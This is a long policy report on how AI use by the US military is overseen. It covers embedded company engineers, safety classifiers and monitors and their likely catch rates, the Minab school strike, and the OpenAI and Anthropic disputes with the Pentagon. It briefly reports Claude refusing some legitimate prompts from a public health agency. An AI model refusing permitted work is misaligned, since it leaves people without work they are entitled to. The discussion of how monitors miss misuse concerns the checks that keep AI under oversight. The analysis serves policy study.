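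At 8.46 two helicopters destroyed the vehicles. The vehicles had been about five and a half kilometres from the troops when the gunship found them, and were fifteen kilometres away when the helicopters struck. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's announcement, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

Another objection failed to reach the captain that morning, though no contractor was involved. Shortly after eight, a military lawyer at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar concluded that the grounds for a strike were insufficient. Headquarters decided to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles instead. But the captain's team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach the captain, headquarters would have had to send a chat message to the drone crew in Nevada, who would have radioed the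 controller to have the captain turn on a satellite phone. The helicopters attacked before anyone did this.

Authority in the province was also split. The Special Forces team reported to its own headquarters, outside NATO's chain of command. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), NATO's regional headquarters supplied the helicopters but had taken no part in planning the operation, and its British commander complained that the two operations centres had no working connection, although they were 600 metres apart.

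The screeners made mistakes too. They reported weapons, but searchers found none in the wreckage. The SAIC analyst had thought the passengers could be hostile, and she told investigators it was not her job to second-guess commanders. Still, she was right about where the vehicles were going.

### The Army's findings

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, was surprised to learn during an interview that the primary screener was a civilian, and asked which company she worked for. The Army's special operations command suggested that she had a conflict of interest, since a contractor might avoid a definite judgment for fear of liability or of losing the contract. McHale disagreed, and found that nothing the screeners did or failed to do had contributed to the strike. He put much of the blame on the drone crew for not passing on assessments that "could have prevented the strike",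 as Holder quotes the report. He also criticised the command posts. The most experienced officers at Kandahar had slept through most of the night, leaving a captain who had been in the job for three weeks to follow the operation.

General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. A letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The United States made condolence payments to the victims' families. In March McChrystal moved to bring most special operations troops under his direct control, though Stars and Stripes could not establish whether the civilian deaths in Uruzgan were the reason.

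In April 2011 a uniformed Air Force analyst in Indiana, watching a firefight in Afghanistan through a drone's camera, typed that three men in view were "friendlies", according to the Portland Press Herald. The drone fired anyway, killing a Marine and a Navy medic. The analyst's message was lost in much the same way as the screener's, so the screener's employment by a company can hardly explain what happened in Uruzgan.

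### Too few people to supervise the contracts

These failures were part of a wider shortage of trained oversight staff. In August 2011 the Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress had set up to examine spending in Iraq and Afghanistan, estimated that waste and fraud had cost between $31 billion and $60 billion. It partly blamed the government for hiring contractors much faster than it trained people to manage them. The GAO repeatedly reported the same problem. Contract representatives in Afghanistan were often soldiers who did the job on top of their main duties. Many lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work, as when an infantry lieutenant might have to decide whether an electrician had wired a barracks safely.

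In principle, the companies that supplied video analysts had financial reasons to perform well. Jerome Traughber, a former Air Force programme manager, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that such contracts carried incentive fees and that the Air Force quickly replaced companies that fell short. He acknowledged that the work had overwhelmed contracting officers and their counterparts in military units during the Afghan surge. Daniel Gordon, who once ran the White House's procurement office, doubted that performance ratings meant much. A bad rating could lead to a lawsuit, so officials tended to rate everyone acceptable.

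Outsiders had trouble even identifying the companies involved. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2015) found three that evidently supplied video analysts, but it could find no matching payment records for them. The work might have been classified, subcontracted, or hidden inside a broader contract. An AI company's engineers could be just as hard to trace if they worked under an integrator's contract.

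### How far the comparison holds for AI engineers

Split authority is the problem most likely to recur. An OpenAI engineer at a combatant command would answer to OpenAI, the Pentagon's AI office and the host unit, and Palantir would also be involved if the models run inside Maven. This resembles the arrangement at Abu Ghraib, where each supervisor could assume that another was watching. The OpenAI arrangement would be better in one respect, because the Pentagon's AI office specialises in what it is buying.

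The Army's inspector general found in 2004 that about a third of the contract interrogators in Iraq had no formal training in military interrogation, and their supervisors knew little about contracts. An AI company's engineers, by contrast, will mostly know their job very well, but few officers could tell good work from bad. A lieutenant can ask another electrician to check the wiring in a barracks, but for a model released last month, the only people able to check the engineer's work may be the engineer's colleagues.

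Their knowledge could also make officers more willing to listen. The drone crew overruled the screeners partly because they were watching the same video and trusted their own interpretation of it. An officer who hears that a model tends to drop details from long reports has no competing impression to weigh against the warning. That seems to give the engineer an advantage over the SAIC analyst, provided the engineer can speak to the officer directly.

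Engineers who understand a new model are also scarce. When SAIC lost its contract, the Air Force could get analysts from the next company, and analysts commonly moved between employers as contracts changed hands. A command can't replace an AI engineer so easily, so it has more reason to take an engineer's objection seriously. But Blackwater was hard to replace too, so the embassy tolerated its behaviour. A scarce supplier is harder to discipline, whether it is restraining its customer or endangering bystanders. Scarcity also protects individual engineers better than it protects their company, since the Pentagon now buys from several AI developers and has already turned against Anthropic over contract terms.

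The evidence that profit corrupts judgment is weaker than critics of contracting might expect. In Uruzgan the company's employee urged caution, while the airmen who wanted the strike had no financial stake in it. But nobody in that chain wanted to kill civilians, so her warning would have served the customer's own aims if it had arrived. OpenAI's red lines concern things the customer might want, such as surveillance inside the United States. Blackwater is the closer precedent for those cases, because its conduct suited the embassy that paid for it, and the investigator who objected had to leave.

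The largest difference is that the government was supposed to oversee the interrogators and guards, whereas OpenAI presents its staff as a check on the government. The screeners came closest to combining the two roles. Uniformed personnel reviewed their work, but one contract analyst told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the main purpose of the job was to make sure mistakes did not kill people. By that standard, the SAIC analyst's work is somewhat encouraging for OpenAI, because a company employee saw what the soldiers had missed while there was still time to act.

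These cases can't establish how often such a warning works, because generals investigate strikes that kill the wrong people and not the ones a pilot holds back from after a screener types "child". Another analyst told the Bureau that video analysts could sometimes tell a crew to abort. The Uruzgan file does establish that the analyst depended on a drone crew to pass on the warning, and that the crew disagreed with it and was free to leave it out. An AI company could negotiate for its staff's warnings to reach the responsible commander unedited, with a record of who received them. Nothing OpenAI has published about its agreement includes such a term.

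## What an embedded employee can see and catch

To catch misuse, an embedded employee needs access to the use, enough context to judge it, time to examine it, and the freedom to call it a problem. If each of these conditions held four times out of five, independently of the others, the employee would catch about 41 per cent of problems (0.8 to the fourth power). The video analyst who doubted in 2010 that a convoy in Uruzgan was attacking had all four and typed a warning, which then failed. AI company staff on a classified network may lack one or more of them and never get as far as giving a warning.

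### Access to the use

A Top Secret clearance doesn't give a person access to every Top Secret file. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs American classified information, the person also needs a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning the government has decided that they require that particular information for an official task. An OpenAI engineer sent to Central Command to repair a logistics tool could therefore sit thirty metres from a team that uses the same model to study targets and have no right to look at its screens.

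This gives the customer considerable control over what the observer sees. The official who decides whether a safety researcher needs to know about a programme may well work for the office that runs it, and checking whether that office is keeping to a contract is an unusual reason to request access.

OpenAI has another way to monitor how its models are used, because it runs the cloud service. It wrote that this arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. But someone with a security clearance and a need to know has to read what its classifiers flag. OpenAI hasn't said whether its staff may read flagged prompts on the classified network, or how long the system keeps them.

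An AI company can see less of how its model is used when people reach it through an integrator's platform. An officer using Maven might click a button to summarise activity at a site, and Palantir's software would then send an OpenAI model forty reports with an instruction to summarise them. OpenAI's record of the request might not include the officer's unit or the purpose of the summary. A Palantir engineer could probably find both, but Palantir isn't responsible for enforcing OpenAI's red lines.

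OpenAI's deal excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, but that exclusion has a similar weakness. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks whether joint task forces that include intelligence staff can use the system, and whether an excluded agency could have another part of the department run a task for it. In the logs, that task would look like ordinary work by a permitted customer.

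Secrecy also limits what employees can do with what they see. Suppose a cleared researcher notices that the model keeps ranking people as suspicious on strange grounds. The colleague who trained the model could say whether this is a known fault, but has no clearance, so the researcher can't show them the prompt or describe the operation. An invented example with the secrets removed may no longer reproduce the fault, and official approval to release the real one could take weeks. An uncleared manager may learn that something is wrong without learning what. OpenAI could ease this problem by getting clearances for a few senior engineers, a lawyer and an executive, although each would still need permission to see the particular programme.

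Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, concedes in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that classified work makes abuse much harder to detect. Barak's example is the National Security Agency, whose overreach the public might never have heard of without Edward Snowden. Snowden worked for a contractor, and his work on the agency's computer systems gave him wider access than most analysts had. People who maintain a system can therefore sometimes see more than more senior staff. But the NSA tightened its controls on system administrators after his disclosures, and an AI company can't count on its engineers having that kind of access.

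### What a log doesn't contain

Suppose a reviewer does get the logs and finds a request to list which of 400 phones spent the night within a kilometre of a depot. This is routine intelligence work if the phones belong to fighters abroad, but it may cross a red line if they belong to Americans and the location data came from a broker. The prompt would be worded the same way in both cases, so the reviewer has to know whose phones they are, where the data came from and what legal authority the user had. That information is usually held outside the logs.

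Strikes are even harder to judge from a log, because their lawfulness depends on what the commander knew and expected. In the warehouse example, the log might include a summary that leaves out the occupied houses. It wouldn't show whether a lawyer raised the houses by phone, a drone took a second look, or the commander called off the attack. Someone reading only the log could be alarmed by a strike that never happened or miss an unlawful one.

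Some abuse can't be detected from any single record. Barak imagines an AI workforce at the American tax authority, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each audit could be proper on its own, and the AI agent doing it can't know why its superiors chose that person. A human, Barak writes, "goes home, reads the news, and can understand the broader context". This is a decent argument for having people in the loop as well as classifiers, but it only works if the same person sees enough of the cases to notice what the people being audited have in common.

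Reviewers may also struggle to establish what the model did. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony from Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026. Chapa said that small changes in input can produce substantially different outputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. A reviewer who reruns last week's prompt on this week's version might get a harmless answer. Company staff have an advantage because they know which version was running and how to test it.

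Buzatu lists five things an officer needs to exercise meaningful judgment over an AI recommendation: its basis, its uncertainty, enough time to assess it, authority to refuse it, and a traceable record. An outside reviewer needs most of these too. A log with only prompts and answers provides part of the traceable record.

### One target every 86 seconds

The first day of the war with Iran had roughly 1,000 targets, or an average of one every 86 seconds. If an AI company had posted one reviewer to each eight-hour shift, with full access to the files, each reviewer would have faced about 333 targets. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each target and took no breaks could have examined 48 of them, or 14 per cent.

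Suppose also that the reviewer recognises half of the problems in the files they examine. The chance of catching a given bad case is then about 7.2 per cent. If there are five bad cases in the shift, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.072)^5, or about 31 per cent, and the chance of catching all five is about two in a million.

The result depends on how the company organises the work, as the table shows. The "filter" is a classifier that picks the 48 files it scores as riskiest, which include half of the bad ones.

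| Arrangement per shift | Chance of catching a given bad case | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, files picked at random | 7.2% | 31% | 0.0002% |
| One reviewer, files picked by the filter | 25% | 76% | 0.1% |
| Seven reviewers, every file examined | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| One reviewer, random files, 5,000 targets a day | 1.4% | 7% | Almost nil |

The last row uses the daily peak that Katrina Manson's history of Maven gives for the programme, as reported by Kane and Chaudhry. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 1,000 targets an hour, and attributes it to Central Command. Over a full day, that would be 24,000 targets, which is hard to reconcile with 13,000 strikes in 38 days, so the daily peak is safer to use.

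These calculations assume that targets arrive evenly, that bad cases are independent, and that the reviewer finishes each file before the strike. The ten minutes and the 50 per cent are guesses, and 50 per cent looks high given how little a log contains. The calculations also fit targets found during a campaign better than those prepared before the war, when a reviewer would have had more than 86 seconds for each.

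The armed forces' own reviewers face the same shortage of time. Buzatu halves the reported total to 500 recommendations and estimates that reviewing each for 15 to 30 minutes would take 16 to 32 people across three shifts, not counting commanders and lawyers. Public reporting describes no review on that scale, though Buzatu notes that this doesn't prove there was none.

Catching one bad case in five would be a respectable result for a watchdog trying to find out whether a system has a problem, but it would not help the people at the other four sites.

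### Why repeated misuse is easier to catch

Mass surveillance gives a reviewer many more chances to catch an improper search. Barak argues that no safety stack is perfect, but that it doesn't have to be perfect to prevent something that happens on a mass scale. This is the best point OpenAI's defenders have, and the arithmetic supports it. If an office runs one improper search every shift, the lone reviewer with a 7.2 per cent chance of catching each one has a 53 per cent chance of catching at least one within ten shifts, 89 per cent within thirty, and 99 per cent within about sixty-two. Even if a classifier catches only one improper search in a thousand, an office that runs 5,000 of them will almost certainly trigger the classifier.

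Catching one search can also expose the rest, because the reviewer can look for others by the same user.

But this calculation assumes that every search gives the reviewer a new chance to raise an alarm. An office could spread its searches over several companies' models, so that no single company saw many. More seriously, the reviewer might see all 5,000 searches and misjudge them all for the same reason. If an official legal opinion declares the programme lawful and the reviewer accepts it, the reviewer is no more likely to raise an alarm at the five-thousandth search than at the first.

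### Freedom to call it a problem

That could easily happen, because the terms in OpenAI's contract are open to dispute. The contract bars "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance of Americans. Laperruque points out that the government generally describes Americans' data in its bulk purchases as incidental, even when it knows in advance that the data will include some Americans. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of them were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans but, by its own reading, did not deliberately track anyone.

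The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. On that view, an analyst who uses an OpenAI model to sort through purchased records isn't conducting surveillance. Laperruque adds that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking such purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, and that no independent court has ruled on them. An embedded employee who objects may therefore be arguing against a legal opinion they aren't allowed to read.

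OpenAI could strengthen its staff's position by listing the searches it considers forbidden, with worked examples, before deployment. An employee could then check a search against the list instead of arguing about what a word means.

Reporting misuse can also put an embedded employee's position at risk. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI doubted that even a one-star general could report serious misuse without Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reassigning them, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). The military can't demote a company engineer, but it can ask the company for a different one, and a company that hopes to sell more to the military has little reason to refuse.

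### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's work for the Israeli military tests whether engineers who support a customer notice mass surveillance. Between October 2023 and June 2024, Israel's defence ministry agreed to buy about 19,000 hours of engineering support and consulting from Microsoft for roughly $10 million, according to leaked documents that the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on in January 2025. In May, after protests by its own employees, Microsoft said internal and external reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

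In August the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud since 2022, largely in the Netherlands. They also reported that Microsoft engineers had worked closely with the unit to secure the data, and one document described the contact as daily. Microsoft opened another review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of the ministry was using.

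Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft had promised not to look at the customer's content, so it worked from its own financial records, documents and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access directly.

The customer's privacy terms had cut off Microsoft's access to the recordings. Microsoft could see how much data was stored, but that didn't reveal what the files were. The engineers may still have known more than headquarters did. The Guardian reported that senior executives were worried that some staff in Israel hadn't been fully open about what they knew of the military's projects. If that worry was justified, the people closest to the customer had access and context but didn't want to raise the problem. Microsoft hasn't published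 enough to show whether this happened.

The case is a problem for Barak's argument. The surveillance was enormous and went on for years, and Microsoft acted only after journalists had described it. OpenAI can fairly reply that Microsoft was renting out storage and had never claimed to monitor its use, whereas OpenAI's classifiers are supposed to examine each prompt. But Microsoft's terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and neither that ban nor thousands of hours of engineering support had led to a public finding of misuse.

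### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) gives a death toll of 168. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, which American forces struck at about the same time.

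The main cause seems to have been old data. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) recounts that the preliminary inquiry pointed to an outdated target code from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The New York Times (2026), the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had historically given Iran's navy less attention. President Trump then made the navy a leading target.

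Information that could have saved the school already existed. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. In 2019 American intelligence analysts noticed and recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, relying on the Los Angeles Times, also reports that investigators found two central failures, the missed note and the unconnected systems.

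The role of AI is less clear. In March, investigators examined whether any AI model or data-processing program was to blame, and officials thought an AI error was unlikely. The New York Times reported at the time that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. By September, reports on the Pentagon's unreleased review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

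The two accounts can both be true. According to the September reports, some Central Command staff had mistakenly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, each side assumed that the check was the other's job. Nothing public indicates that a model labelled a school as a naval base. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than these findings.

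It is still unknown whether Claude handled any material about the school. The Pentagon hasn't released its findings, although lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. In mid-November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still relied on evidence available outside the government to assess the strike's legality.

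An embedded employee reading prompts that morning would very probably have missed it. The file described the target as a military site, an officer approved the strike, and no red line was involved. The 2019 note was in another system, which the employee would have had no reason, and perhaps no permission, to open.

An engineer could have done more good some weeks earlier. A Palantir engineer who knew that Maven didn't check the age of its intelligence could have corrected, in one sentence, officers who talked as though it did. Contractors are there to give this kind of technical advice. The engineer doesn't need access to any particular target to give it, but has to be in the room when officers discuss what they expect the software to do.

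Old data is also a recurring fault, even though each strike it causes is a single event. Suppose that 5 per cent of the sites on a target list had changed use since the last update. Someone who compared sixty random entries with recent satellite images would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one outdated entry. At ten minutes per entry, the check would take ten hours. Finding one wouldn't necessarily identify the school in Minab, but it would give a commander good reason to have the whole list checked before using it.

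Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Unless someone measures what the new checks catch, relying on them carries the same risk as the old expectation about Maven. Company engineers could test the checks by giving the software fifty sites that analysts know have changed and counting how many it flags.

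### Who else is watching

Several kinds of government staff have the job of catching such problems, and the White House has recently arranged for private auditors too. The ratings in the table are judgments based on each group's legal role and the events above.

| Observer | Access | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded AI company employee | The company's own system, sometimes live, and little beyond it | Strong on the model, weak on law and intelligence | Outside the chain of command, but the employer wants the contract |
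| Military lawyer | The target file and the commander, before the strike | Strong on law, usually weak on models | Moderate: a professional duty of candour, within a military career |
| Civilian-harm specialist | Maps, imagery and plans, before the strike | Strong on who lives and works near a target | Moderate: works for the command |
| Inspector general | Records across the department, mostly afterwards | Strong on investigation, mixed on AI | High in law, less secure in practice |
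| Weapons tester | The system before it enters service | Strong on testing, stretched by new models | High: reports to Congress as well as the secretary |
| Outside auditor under the White House accord | The company's internal controls. Access to classified use is unknown | Depends on the firm | Uncertain: the company hires the auditor |

Civilian-harm specialists were the most likely to have noticed a football pitch. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for mapping civilian presence around targets before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed since. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that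 Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

The other government observers have lost people or protection too. Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Military lawyers can still tell a commander that a strike is unlawful, but they will remember those dismissals. A month earlier, President Trump had fired the inspectors general of the Pentagon and many other agencies. The law also lets the defence secretary block an inspector general's inquiry into sensitive operations, as long as Congress is told.

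In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing from 94 people to 46. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has since gone from one supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, and that a board set up in January 2026 can waive any testing requirement that isn't in a statute. They also note that NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum on AI in national security, made assurance a priority without assigning it to an office or funding it.

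Official investigations depend on leaders' attitudes as well as on staff numbers. Just Security reports that a retired service member told researchers the command environment shapes "what the commander deems worthy of inquiry", and mentions Hegseth's scorn for "stupid rules of engagement" in the same context. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Four months later, the Pentagon had published nothing.

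The outside auditors are too new to judge. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment comes from a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor with the right clearances could check whether OpenAI's classifiers work on the classified network and whether anybody reads what they flag. Palantir, whose software Central Command's staff had expected to detect old data, isn't among the six, so the accord doesn't provide for an auditor there.

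Embedded employees know more about the models than any of these observers, and they are among the few whose numbers are growing. They are a poor replacement for the people who have left. An engineer can tell officers that Maven doesn't check how old an image is, but somebody else has to look at a newer image, recognise a school and have the authority to take it off the target list.

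## What an employee or company can do after finding misuse

Suppose an OpenAI engineer at a combatant command learns that an office there has used the company's model to run 600 searches on Americans' movements, using location data from a broker. OpenAI's contract bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. The office's lawyer has advised that the searches may continue because the Americans are in the data only incidentally. The engineer and the company have seven possible responses between them. The speeds in the table are estimates.

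| Response | Who can block it | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Object to the officer in charge | The officer, by carrying on | Minutes |
| Report inside the company | A manager, or secrecy rules that keep the details from managers | Hours to weeks |
| Tighten the safety stack | Company executives, and perhaps the Pentagon | Hours for a filter, weeks or more for retraining |
| Invoke the contract | The Pentagon, by reading the terms differently | Months or years |
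| Withdraw the model | Company executives, or a government order to keep supplying it | Hours to months |
| Go to an inspector general or Congress | The defence secretary, in some sensitive cases | Months |
| Resign | Nobody | At once, but the searches continue |

### Objecting, and reporting to the company

The engineer can tell the officer in charge that the searches look forbidden. That may be enough if the officer didn't know about the contract's limits. If the officer disagrees, the engineer can refuse to help, but the office can run its searches without an engineer. A refusal has more effect earlier, when somebody still has to connect the broker's data.

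Asking how the military used its model can harm a company. An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president. Two months later, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael listed the executive's question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a security threat.

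Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the record doesn't show what worried the executive, who may have doubted Claude's competence rather than the operation's legality. The record also doesn't show that Anthropic tried to stop anything. A cautious company lawyer could conclude from this that engineers should keep such questions to themselves.

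The engineer can also report the searches to OpenAI. A manager with the right clearance could take the matter to executives the same day, but a manager without it may have to wait weeks for permission to see the details. Executives can block the report by deciding that the office's lawyer is probably right. The engineer still needs the executives, because only the company can change the safety stack, invoke the contract or withdraw the model.

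### Changing the safety stack

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update the classifiers that check for breaches of its red lines. It could add a filter that blocks searches of purchased location data for American phones, or train its next model to refuse them. Apart from withdrawing the model, these are the only responses that could stop further searches without the Pentagon's cooperation.

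Cloud-only deployment, another of OpenAI's safeguards, doesn't by itself give the developer control of the model. Cloud providers helped deploy Claude for the Pentagon too, yet Anthropic couldn't see users' prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The version for national security work had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in its contracts.

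If OpenAI runs its own classifiers on the classified network, its agreement is stronger than Anthropic's was on this point, as OpenAI claimed. Amodei disagreed, calling the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to staff that leaked in March. The contract's oversight section is redacted, so the public can't tell who is right.

### When the filter blocks something lawful

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo. Its section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier would prefer stricter limits.

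The memo also directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, reads this as covering technical safety controls as well as contract terms. The agency that buys for civilian departments has since proposed a similar rule that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of their suppliers' policies.

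Suppose the office's lawyer is right that the 600 searches are legal, but OpenAI's filter blocks the next one anyway. OpenAI can cite its discretion over the safety stack, while the Pentagon can cite the contract, which allows it to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The published passages don't establish which prevails. Tillipman thinks the memo indicates that the department doesn't want to rely on a model that refuses lawful requests.

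OpenAI would probably get its way on the first day, because it runs the filter. The Pentagon would have more power after that, because it can threaten to buy from a competitor and the president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, may require Pentagon approval for changes to the filter.

Officials can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A filter on location searches could also do harm if it stopped a team from tracing the phone of a kidnapped American.

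### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from contract document P00003, which the Pentagon released to The Intercept in a public records lawsuit. The document describes models for national security work that OpenAI would test and refine. A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of version P00003 that day.

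OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed agreement does not include it. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct one but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase doesn't appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

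OpenAI may well be right, since government offices do release the wrong file and the Pentagon now gives the same account. The 6 February paper is the best evidence against that account. Only the signed version can settle the question. Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon asked for such a model during the negotiations.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means a model with few or no safeguards. OpenAI could still run classifiers around a model that seldom refuses, but those classifiers would have to catch everything that trained refusals might have stopped.

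### Invoking the contract, or ending it

OpenAI says that if the government breaks the terms, "we could terminate" the agreement, as with any contract. Before that, OpenAI could complain that the searches breach the ban on tracking Americans, but Tillipman argues that such complaints come too late. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards, which can take months or years. An office that runs 20 searches a day would run another 7,300 during a year-long dispute.

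Money is also a poor remedy for surveillance, because the people whose phones the office tracked are not parties to the contract. OpenAI's 2025 award was an other transaction agreement, so the company has only the dispute procedures it negotiated. OpenAI hasn't published those procedures, but they could be better than the standard ones and might include a right to suspend service during a dispute.

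Tillipman also objects that the government decides what the terms mean while it is using the model. The ban on surveillance opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI can read this phrase as extra support for the ban, but the Pentagon could read it as a condition that allows tracking its lawyers consider legal.

The weapons clause has the same problem. OpenAI's red line rules out directing autonomous weapons, but under the contract the system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Even if the contract holds the Pentagon to the directive in force when OpenAI signed, the Pentagon can interpret that directive loosely.

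Ending the agreement would stop the searches but would also take the model away from every other user, including people planning hospital flights. The Pentagon may therefore doubt that OpenAI would end it over one office's misuse. The government might also try to keep the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

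OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance after public pressure, the fastest known change to its terms. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users had boycotted ChatGPT. Those critics could read the contract language they were arguing about, but the engineer who knows about the 600 searches can't legally tell the public about them if they are classified.

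### What happened when Anthropic said no

Anthropic refused certain uses in advance, not after finding misuse, but its dispute with the Pentagon is still the best available test of the consequences of refusing. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's general AI platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

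Amodei gave practical reasons in emails to Michael. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would either treat the company as a danger to national security, by designating it a supply-chain risk and shutting it out, or treat it as essential, by using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the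 national interest, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

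Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for banning contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin added that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

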